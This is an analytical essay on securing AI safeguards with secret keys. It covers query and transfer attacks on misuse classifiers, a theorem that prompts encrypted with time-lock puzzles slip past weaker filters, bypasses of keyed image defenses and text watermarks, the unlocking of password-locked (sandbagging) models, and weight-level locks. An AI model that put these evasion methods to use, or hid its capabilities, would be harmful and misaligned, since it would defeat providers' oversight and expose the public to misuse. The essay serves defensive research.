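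Queries also reveal some information about the weights. Each query in the attack by Davies and colleagues returned a yes or a no, which is at most one bit, so 660,000 queries gave at most about 80 kilobytes. Even a small language model takes up a gigabyte or more, so the attackers cannot have reconstructed the classifier. They only had to find one kind of input that it misjudged. A classifier's answers give hints about where to search because similar inputs tend to get similar scores, whereas a wrong guess at an AES key gives no hint about which other keys are closer to the right one.

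The weights also depend on the design, since they come from a training procedure that other people can imitate. Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on one open-weights model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, treating its weights as hidden. The attacks succeeded with 15% of harmful requests. The same kind of attack succeeded with 36% when they ran it directly on the smaller Qwen3 4B, so the attacks lost much of their effectiveness in the transfer. Yang and colleagues also found that attacks developed on one model worked on a defended model that another team had released.

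Neither of those studies involved a classifier against misuse. The closest evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared how their classifiers ranked about 7,000 attacks. Two classifiers of different sizes, trained on the same kind of data, agreed more closely than the larger one did with the probe, so they combined the probe with a classifier instead of using two classifiers. The result also suggests that if Anthropic had to replace a stolen classifier with another of the same kind, the new one would share many of its weaknesses. None of these studies measured how many attacks would still work after such a replacement.

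Providers have a good reply to this, which is that they can watch for attacks and respond to them, whereas a cipher can't count the keys an eavesdropper has tried. A provider sees every query an attacker makes, and can limit the number, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and retrain the classifier on the attacks it has caught. Davies and colleagues think their attack would be difficult to stop by judging each exchange separately. They recommend monitoring many exchanges together, because the attack is flagged so often while it is learning.

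Bans could make the attack much more expensive. If the system blocked one in ten of the 660,000 queries, and the provider closed an account after ten blocks, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts. At $5 each to set up, they would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. The total depends on how hard it is to open a new account, and on whether the provider can tell an attacker from a chemistry student who keeps triggering false alarms.

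This makes a hosted classifier more like a bank card's PIN than a cipher. A patient search will find its weaknesses, so the provider relies on catching the searcher first. That works only while the searcher has to use the provider's servers.

Keeping the weights secret therefore matters a great deal, but replacing a leaked classifier restores less security than replacing a leaked key. A bank can replace a customer's leaked code with one that is as good as the old. When a provider trains a new classifier after a leak, an attacker who has studied the first already knows a good deal about the second.

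### What a weaker filter cannot catch

The weaknesses described so far were all mistakes by particular classifiers, which better training might correct. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for some models, some harmful prompts would get past any filter weaker than the model it protects.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and publishes *n* with a starting number *r*. To solve the puzzle, one squares *r*, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder, then squares that, and so on *t* times. The solution is

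r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The maker, who knows the primes, has a shortcut. Suppose *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, so that *n* = 77, with *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60. The remainder is 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the maker would still finish almost at once, while the solver would have to do every squaring.

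In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. To do this, the attacker has a language model write a harmless prompt, such as a question about gardening. A model normally uses random numbers to choose each fragment of its text, but the attacker supplies the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted request instead. Those digits look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other question about gardening.

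The model that receives the prompt works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with much less computing time cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless one. If it blocked both, it would also block the gardeners who send harmless prompts.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, that there is a large variety of innocent prompts to hide among, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, since providers want filters that use little compute. In Anthropic's 2026 design, only the probe checks about 94% of traffic, and the second-stage classifier comes from a smaller model than the one it protects.

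The assumption about the model is harder to accept. The theorem establishes that filtering fails for some model, and Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They concede that its behaviour is contrived. An ordinary chat model does not decode its users' choice of words and perform billions of squarings before it answers, and a provider that trains its own model has no reason to teach it to. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them. They cite a flaw in Ethereum programs that seemed only theoretical until a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016.

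They also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the filter fails even if it has at least as much time as the model. This is a true cryptographic key, but the attacker holds it and the provider's filter lacks it.

A model that has unpacked a hidden request for a nerve agent still has to write the instructions, and an output classifier could catch them whatever the prompt looked like. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for checking answers, but it applies only where the harm is itself hard to recognise, as in a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

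The attacker in the theorem's proof does not need to know anything about the filter, so a provider would gain nothing by keeping the filter's weights secret. The filter would instead need more computing time or a view inside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, but their proof does not cover a filter that can read the model's activations. Anthropic's probe reads them, and if a model had just decrypted a request for a weapon, its activations might well reveal the request. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a probe would detect it.

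## Secret keys and randomness in machine-learning defenses

Refusal training and hosted classifiers were not designed around a secret key. Some researchers have tried to build a key into a learned defense so that they could publish everything else, as a cipher's designer does. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing a photograph so slightly that a person would not notice.

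To find such a change, an attacker usually calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would push the classifier towards a wrong answer. This requires tracing the pixel's effect through the whole classifier. Keyed defenses add a secret step at the start, which their designers hoped would make the calculation impossible.

### Scrambling the picture

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, cited Kerckhoffs's second rule and put a secret shuffle in front of the classifier. The shuffle, which is the key, rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way, and the classifier learns from the shuffled images. With 784 pixels per image, there are 784! possible keys, a number with more than 1,900 digits. The attacker knows the method, the classifier's design and the training images, and can see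 the answer to any query, but cannot look inside the running system.

On handwritten digits, attacks raised the error rate of ordinary classifiers from 1% to between 92% and 100%. Classifiers with the shuffle misclassified 1.4% to 3% of unaltered images and 9% to 18% of altered ones. On small pictures of clothing, their error rate was about 11% without an attack and between 12% and 28% with one. The researchers seem to have made the altered images using the ordinary classifiers, so these figures do not measure how well the shuffle resists an attacker who adapts to it.

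Shuffling a whole image also separates neighbouring pixels, which a classifier needs to process together. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues tried the method on small colour photographs in a follow-up paper, *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019). The error rate on unaltered images rose from 21% to 47%, and combining 25 classifiers with different keys reduced it only to 39%.

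In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) kept more of the picture intact by shuffling only within small blocks. A 4 × 4-pixel block contains 48 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The key rearranges those numbers the same way in every block, so there are 48!, or about 10⁶¹, possible keys. They also assumed a stronger attacker, who has the classifier's weights as well as the method.

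On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the defended classifier got 91.8% of unaltered images right, compared with 95.5% for an undefended one. The strongest attacks always succeeded against the undefended classifier, but none of the attacks that AprilPyone and Kiya tried on the defended one succeeded more than about 5% of the time.

Another version of the defense, in which the key inverted half of the 48 numbers, did much worse. An attacker with the weights could start with a random guess at the key, change it slightly, and keep the change whenever the classifier got more images right. Attacks using the resulting key succeeded 78% of the time. This kind of search doesn't work against AES, but it works here because the classifier performs nearly as well with a nearly correct key as with the correct one.

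### Attacks that leave the key alone

The shuffling version withstood the same search for its key. But Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, showed that an attacker with the weights did not need the key. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a new first stage to replace the secret shuffle, until the two together labelled ordinary training images correctly. They then used the usual methods to make images that fooled this copy, and those images also fooled the original. In their test, the defended classifier labelled 97% of unaltered images correctly and none of the altered ones.

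Taran and colleagues had foreseen this kind of bypass and relied on the system's owner to keep attackers from seeing the system's internal values. Their defense therefore requires the owner to protect both the secret key and the machine that uses it.

Rusu and colleagues proposed a stronger defense in which a 64-bit key controls how a small neural network re-encodes each image before classification. With the right key, the classifier was 93% accurate. With 100,000 randomly chosen keys, it averaged about 30% and reached at most 57%, so guessing the key was of little use to an attacker. Attacks made without the key still cut accuracy to 35%. This was far better than the result with the shuffle, but the researchers did not claim that their defense was robust.

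A cipher can turn the same message into completely different text under each key, but a classifier defended with a secret key must label a cat as a cat under every key. Classifiers trained with different keys therefore agree about nearly all ordinary images, and they may also make the same mistakes about altered ones. If an altered image fools 90 out of every 100 classifiers that differ only in their keys, an attacker who does not know the key will succeed nine times out of ten. Making the key longer does not help if the image still fools the same share of classifiers.

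*Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) tested this. The attacker made up a key, used it to train a classifier from the same public model as the defender, and looked for images that fooled this imitation. The researchers made some of the defender's classifiers by retraining all the public model's weights to work with the secret shuffle. They made the others with LoRA, which trained only about 1.6% as many weights. The table shows the share of images that each classifier got right.

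| Size of shuffled blocks | Full retraining, no attack | Full retraining, attacker's own key | LoRA, no attack | LoRA, attacker's own key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 83.4% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 51.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 82.6% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 7.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 82.0% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 0.7% |

The LoRA classifiers with larger blocks had far more possible keys and did far worse. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA training did not fully adapt the model to the shuffle. The fully retrained classifiers did well, but this attacker did not have their weights, which the bypass attack requires. Full retraining took about 15 hours on four data-centre processors, and the owner would have to repeat it to replace a leaked key.

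A keyed classifier may still be possible. Rusu and colleagues cite a theoretical argument from 2020 that a classifier could in principle make the alterations that fool it too hard to compute, much as a cipher makes its key too hard to compute. They say that building one for a practical task, such as recognising images, is an open problem.

### A different key for each copy

In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) used keys for a more limited purpose. They aimed to stop an attack developed on one copy of a classifier from working on other copies. They imagined a firm that sells security cameras with the same classifier to banks and households. A burglar could buy a cheap camera, find out how to fool it, and use the same trick in the bank's vault. Sitatapatra therefore trains each copy with a different key. The attacker may know the whole method and own a protected camera, but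 does not know the key used for the bank's camera.

A key includes a formula and a limit, such as

2x² + 3x + 5 < 6,

where *x* is one of the classifier's activations. Training discourages activations that break the limit. If *x* is 0.2, the formula gives 5.68, which is allowed. If *x* is 1, it gives 10, and the camera raises an alarm. An image designed to fool a copy with a different formula may well break this one's limit. The key also sets random scaling factors inside the classifier, which make the copies develop differently during training.

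The results depended on the attack. In one test on CIFAR-10, a forceful attack reduced accuracy to 3% on the copy it was developed on and to 21% on a second copy, but the second copy's alarm flagged more than 95% of the altered images. A gentler attack reduced the second copy's accuracy from its normal level of about 94% to 61%, and the alarm flagged fewer than 1% of the altered images.

Similar formulas also gave similar classifiers. When Shumailov and colleagues changed 3x to 4x in the formula above, attacks on the new copy worked almost as well on the old one. There are therefore far fewer useful keys than formulas. The researchers suggest a separate key for each bank and perhaps several dozen for the mass market, and they accept that anyone with access to a protected camera can still find ways to fool it.

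Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same weights that Gmail was running. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases.

They first tried retraining the model and keeping the new weights secret. An attacker who practised on one similar model then succeeded only 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. But an attacker who trained many such models and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as one who had the real weights. Replacing a leaked classifier with another of the same kind therefore added little security here, and the same may be true of the classifiers around hosted language models. Hiding which parts of a file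 the model reads also failed against a well-equipped attacker, who could work out the likely positions by sending test files.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues then developed a better defense, which borrows from cryptography and lets the defender keep a small set of secrets. Gmail now uses it. An attacker with ample resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The researchers wanted the model to be hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's malware detection, but did not try to make fooling it impossible.

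### A new secret for every query

A defender can also choose a new random secret for every query, for example by resizing each image by a random amount or adding random noise before classifying it. These secrets meet the conditions for a key.

The attacker cannot predict the defense's random draw but can simulate thousands of similar draws and look for an image that fools the classifier under as many of them as possible. One defense based on random changes to the image came second in a 2017 competition. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that its designers had not tested it against an attacker who knew what the changes were. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues report in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that other researchers later defeated it by including the same random changes in their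 attack.

The image doesn't even have to work under most draws. Suppose that it fools the classifier under only 20% of them. Each try then fails with probability 0.8, and the probability that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

After twenty tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is nearly 99%. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A classifier without randomness always gives the same answer for the same image, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues compared two versions of a defense that classifies 100 noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. One version used fresh noise on each try, and the other used fixed noise. As the number of tries rose, the version with fresh noise became less accurate than the one with fixed noise.

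A defender could use a secret key to calculate the noise from the image, so that identical images always get identical noise. An attacker would then change an unimportant pixel before each try to get new noise. Limiting the number of tries is a more useful remedy.

Lucas and colleagues also examined how much of the protection in such defenses came from randomness. One such defense adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed pattern of noise, and 83% with two alternating patterns. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. Most of the protection evidently came from the cleaning. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded similarly from the defenses they broke in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that randomness rarely helps unless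 the design has a principled reason to include it.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise text its model generated, for example in a disinformation campaign. It does not stop the model from answering a harmful request. Unlike the classifiers above, a watermark has a natural use for a key, because the provider wants to detect a pattern that other people cannot.

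A language model often has several good choices for the next fragment of text. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed using a secret key to influence the choice. Suppose, for simplicity, that each fragment is a whole word. Before each word, the software combines the key with the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. After "the weather was", for example, "pleasant" and "lovely" might be equally good choices. If the key makes "pleasant" green after "was", the software will choose it more often. After a different word, "pleasant" may be red.

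To check a text, the provider uses the key to reconstruct the lists and counts the green words. In unmarked text about half the words should be green by chance. If *G* of the *T* words are green, the detection score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how far the count is above average in standard deviations. For a text of 100 words with 70 green ones,

z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4.

An unmarked text of that length would have 70 or more green words only about once in 25,000 cases. Short texts give much weaker evidence. With 18 green words out of 25, a text scores 2.2, and an unmarked text would score at least that high about 2% of the time.

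The key can be a short random number, and the method can be public. Somebody who tries the wrong key will usually find that about half the words are green, and they can't tell from the count whether the guess was close. The provider can start using a new key at any time, as long as it keeps the old one for checking older texts. But the provider has to control the software that picks the words, because the operator of an open-weights model can leave the watermark out.

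Every watermarked answer reveals a little about the lists. If a model writes "pleasant" after "was" twice as often as similar models do, the word is probably on the green list in that position. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed in 2024 that an attacker spending less than $50 on queries could learn enough of these preferences to forge or remove several leading watermarks more than 80% of the time, without finding the key.

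Better cryptography can stop attackers from learning a watermark's pattern from a model's answers. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed such a watermark in 2023. Without the key, nobody can tell watermarked answers from ordinary ones, however many they collect, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

They can still erase it by rewriting the text. In the scheme with green and red lists, a word reliably keeps its colour only if the word before it stays the same. Suppose another model paraphrases the 100-word text and leaves only 30 of these word pairs intact. About 70% of those 30 words will still be green, but only half of the other 70, which gives 21 + 35 = 56 green words. The score falls from 4 to 1.2, and about one unmarked text in seven would score at least as high.

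Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2023 that this problem goes beyond any one scheme. Their attacker makes many small random changes to a text and keeps those that do not make it worse. An attacker who can make such changes and judge the quality of the result can eventually remove any watermark, even without knowing the key or the type of watermark.

A secret key stops only attacks that require knowing the key. Forging a well-designed watermark requires it, so keeping the key secret prevents forgery. Erasing the watermark does not require the key, and neither did fooling the classifier that the secret shuffle was meant to protect, so a longer or better-guarded key would not have stopped either attack.

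## Capabilities locked behind a key or a login

A key would be more useful than it was for those classifiers and watermarks if nobody could use a dangerous ability without it. A developer could, for example, lock a model's ability to write attack code and give the key only to people who defend computer networks, instead of trying to recognise harmful requests.

### A password in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password that the user types into the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and badly otherwise. They built these models to study a problem in safety testing, not to serve as a safeguard. When developers test a new model for dangerous abilities, they may miss one that the model has but does not show. The researchers wanted to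 know whether further training would bring out such an ability, so they needed models with abilities they had hidden themselves.

To lock a model's programming ability, the researchers collected two sets of answers to the same problems, good ones from a capable model with 7 billion parameters and bad ones from a much weaker model. They then trained the capable model to answer well when given the password and to imitate the weak model otherwise. They also locked other models' abilities in mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU exam questions.

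Next they trained the locked models on correct answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a page of code. Even when each subject had its own password, training on examples from one subject usually unlocked the others.

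An attacker who has no correct examples but can recognise a good answer can use trial and error. The locked model attempts many problems, the attacker trains it on the successful attempts, and the cycle repeats. This method recovered most of the programming ability. It worked badly for mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. A password may therefore partly protect an ability that attackers cannot demonstrate themselves, such as designing a new weapon. But training the model on correct answers in some other locked subject might unlock that ability too.

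Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build strong locks, and a determined developer could probably build stronger ones. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as many examples as it did for models locked later.

A longer password would not help against this attack, because the model's ability to program does not depend on the password. Training has only made the model answer badly when the password is missing, and further training can undo this, just as it can remove refusals.

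### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts the lock in the weights rather than the prompt. Anyone can download its Tiered Language Models and run them as ordinary models. A secret key lists pairs of components to swap. Swapping them rearranges about 5% of the weights, without changing their values, and makes the model more capable.

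Swapping two steps of a calculation can change its result without changing any of the numbers in it. Suppose that one step multiplies by 3 and the next adds 4. Starting from 2, the result is

(2 × 3) + 4 = 10.

If the steps change places, it is

(2 + 4) × 3 = 18.

Someone who has the file can see both steps but does not know that they should be swapped. In a Tiered Language Model, each swap exchanges two small components of the same kind between different layers. These are either attention heads, which pass information between different parts of the text, or single neurons from the feed-forward weights.

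A developer cannot simply choose a key for a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped a random 5% of the weights in Qwen3 8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%, so they trained their own models from scratch in two stages.

In the first stage, both arrangements learn from public text. The 5% of weights that the key moves learn only from the errors of the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learn from the errors of both. Since the public arrangement has no influence on the weights that move, it learns to work without relying on them. Training both arrangements at every step would double the compute. Training the keyed one at every twentieth step worked nearly as well and added only about 5% more compute.

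In the second stage, the developer applies the key and trains the model on private material, changing only the movable weights. Those weights are still part of the public model too, so the training minimises

(error on the private material with the key) + β × (change in the public model's behaviour).

The number β determines how strongly the training protects the public model from changes. El Feghali and colleagues set it to 0.1.

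The researchers tested the method on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. Models this small have no dangerous abilities worth locking, so they used harmless substitutes. As the larger model trained on Spanish text, it became steadily better at predicting Spanish with the key but no better without it. On a test of following instructions, its win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85% with the key and fell to about 15% without it.

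The smaller model learned the age, profession, hobby and salary of 400 invented people. The researchers gave it three facts about a person and asked for the fourth. It always recalled the fourth fact with the key and never without it.

### Three attacks on the lock

El Feghali and colleagues also tested attackers who had all the weights but not the whole key. In one test, the attacker knew a random part of the key and applied only those swaps. The model recalled almost nothing until the attacker knew more than 90% of the key, after which recall rose steeply.

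A good key should behave this way, unlike the image-classifier key, which an attacker could guess step by step. But the number of biographies recalled is a crude measure of progress, and an attacker might find a finer one. The keyed model also writes good English, so an attacker could try different swaps and keep those that make ordinary English text easier for the model to predict. El Feghali and colleagues did not test this, but they list a structured search for the key among the attacks that still need study.

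Another attack looked for traces that training had left in the weights. The neurons that the key moves tended to have smaller weights than the others. The researchers told the attacker how many components the key moves, and the attacker picked that many, choosing those with the smallest weights. About 54% of the picks were correct (an F1 score of about 54%), so the attacker found just over half of the key's components.

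The attacker would still have to work out which components to swap with each other. Four components can form pairs in only three ways. If any two could be swapped, 100 components could form pairs in

99 × 97 × 95 × … × 3 × 1 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁸

ways, far more than the number of AES-128 keys. A real key moves many more components than that. The traces in the weights would shorten a search, but no one could complete it by brute force.

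In the remaining attack, the attacker had half of the biographies and trained the public model on them. After 100 passes, the model had learned that half perfectly but could recall no facts from the other half. El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, which training on a few examples can unlock.

The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's, whereas a good computer program demonstrates a general skill. A harder test would be to train the public model on a little Spanish and see whether it learned faster than a model that had never had a Spanish lock. Faster learning would mean that some of the locked ability was leaking into the public model. The researchers did not report such a test, although a developer would probably want to lock skills as well as facts.

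They acknowledge that their largest model is tiny by current standards, that they tried only three kinds of attack, and that they offer no proof of security. A larger model might leak in ways that theirs did not.

### A lock that nobody can change

This key comes much closer to meeting the five conditions than the refusal direction did. It is small: El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the most compact version for the 180-million-parameter model would be 5.85 KiB, or about 48,000 bits. That is about 370 times as long as an AES-128 key but still small enough to email. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it would be about 266 KiB. The key is also random, because software draws it before training begins.

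Two more conditions are harder to judge: neither using the system nor studying it should reveal the key. Nobody has recovered a key so far, but an attacker can examine a downloaded model for years, and its weights contain traces of the key.

The key fails the condition on replacement. The first stage of training prepares the model for one particular set of swaps, so a new key means retraining the model from the beginning. Training the 650-million-parameter model took three and a half days on eight data-centre processors, and retraining a leading model would be enormously expensive. Even then, the leaked key would unlock every copy of the old version, as the Xing key still unlocked DVDs already sold.

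An authorised user can also leak the locked abilities without leaking the key. In El Feghali and colleagues' software, applying the key moves the weights to their new places. The user can then save the result as an ordinary model file and put it online. Anyone who downloads it can use the locked abilities without a key. All users at the same level have the same key, so a leaked key does not identify who leaked it.

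Suppose that a developer gives the key to 200 organisations, each with a 1% chance of leaking it or the unlocked model in a given year. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Careful selection could lower the risk for each organisation, but a single leak makes the ability available to everyone permanently.

The developer could instead publish a model without the ability and send authorised users an adapter, a separate file of extra weights that adds it. Attackers who had only the public model would then have nothing to unlock, and an authorised user leaking the adapter would be no worse than one leaking a key. El Feghali and colleagues prefer a key because it is much smaller (by a factor of 560 for their smaller model), one model can serve everybody, and outside researchers can study all the weights. These are real conveniences, but they do not make the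 ability more secure than an adapter would.

### Checking the account instead

A provider that hosts its own model can keep the unlocked weights to itself. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a lock for companies that want to charge separately for features such as mathematics or programming. It does not use passwords in prompts, because customers can share them and attackers may be able to extract them from the weights. Instead, the provider checks the customer's account and attaches adapters that make the model refuse any feature the customer has not bought. In the paper's tests, jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Like a classifier, the lock works only on the provider's servers.

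AI companies now control dangerous abilities in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how both companies use selective access to help decide which defenders may use their most capable models for cybersecurity. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. In April it began expanding the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

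Anthropic started with a smaller group. It believed its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model would go to a group of large companies, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition in June of about 150 organisations, which had to meet the company's security requirements. Since October, members have belonged to a broader verification program with three levels of access.

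These programs depend on credentials, which prove that a request comes from an approved account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants to OpenAI's program must pass a government ID check. Approved individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that stores a cryptographic key. According to OpenAI's help page, the device must make that key impossible to copy.

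When the user logs in, the server sends a fresh random number. The device signs the number with its secret key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who records the exchange cannot reuse it for the next login, because the server will send a different number.

This credential meets all five conditions. The device picks a small key at random, logging in does not reveal it, and anyone may study the published standard. A user who loses the device can register another, and the provider does not have to change the model.

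### Taking access away

The provider can also end a user's access without the user's cooperation. For example, OpenAI may withdraw an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security, and turning it back on does not automatically restore access.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had to disable both models for all customers that night. The developer of an open-weights model could not have obeyed such an order. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said in a message Willison also quotes that it would begin restoring access the next day.

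Revoking access helps only if the provider knows whose access to revoke. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was located. Two weeks later they reportedly still had access, although they had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

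If the report is right, part of the protection depended on outsiders not knowing the model's location. People could guess the location from earlier examples, as they could a router password that follows a formula. The group did not break any cryptography. The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

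The people in the chat group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not have its weights. Once Anthropic identified the route they had used, it could cut off their access, leaving them with only the answers they had saved. If an authorised user of a Tiered Language Model had shared the unlocked version with the group, its members could have kept using it indefinitely.

### Who is asking and what they want

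Credentials can determine which safeguards apply to a request. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The dangerous ability is in the shared weights, so anyone who stole the weights would not need a credential.

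OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example with three levels of access. A user asked for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused under ordinary access, but the same model wrote the program under trusted access. When the user then asked to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specially approved users, built a tool for the attack and tried it on a test server.

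A classifier cannot make these distinctions from the wording alone. Suppose 1,000 people send the first request in identical words, 950 to test their own websites and 50 to attack someone else's. A classifier that reads only the request has to allow all of them or block all of them. If an identity check approves 800 of the defenders and two of the attackers, the provider can answer those 802 people and refuse the rest. This stops 48 attackers from getting the program, but two still get it, and 150 defenders get no help.

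A credential identifies an account, but it does not show who is using the account or what they will do with an answer. An honest employee may become dishonest, or may be tricked into submitting a request for an attacker. A hardware key makes an account difficult to steal, but its owner can still log in and let someone else use the account.

Both companies therefore keep other safeguards for approved users. OpenAI still blocks requests for help stealing passwords or spreading malware, and warns members that the model itself may still refuse. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also blocks prohibited uses for every participant. These safeguards are still classifiers and refusal training, with the same weaknesses they have for everyone else. The programs also deliberately relax some of these safeguards.

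Providers also watch what approved users do. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. Monitoring makes a credential more useful because the provider can connect a suspicious series of requests to a verified person and close the account. But when a user asks to test an exploit on a website, the provider still has to find out whether the user has permission to attack that site.

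## Whether public scrutiny helps safeguards that have no key

Outside researchers found many of the weaknesses described so far, and most of them published what they found. Cryptographers welcome this kind of attention. Their case for openness has three premises:

1. Disclosure costs little, because the key stays secret.
2. Outsiders find flaws that the designers missed.
3. The designers can fix the flaws before anyone exploits them, or soon afterwards.

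If all these conditions hold, disclosing a design makes it more secure. Disclosure is riskier when there is no key, but it could still be worthwhile if outsiders found enough flaws and developers could fix them.

### A flaw found in time

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK's designers included researchers from Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a Dutch research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). They entered it in a competition that NIST opened in 2022 for signature schemes that would withstand attacks by quantum computers. Entrants must publish their designs in full so that anyone can look for flaws.

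HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on it in July. A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography had set Claude Mythos Preview to work on the scheme. The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs to find a symmetry in the lattice, the regular grid of points that HAWK is based on. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one there.

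The discovery cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. A machine performing a trillion steps a second would have needed about seven months before the discovery and would now need about a quarter of a second. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as the designers intended, which removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

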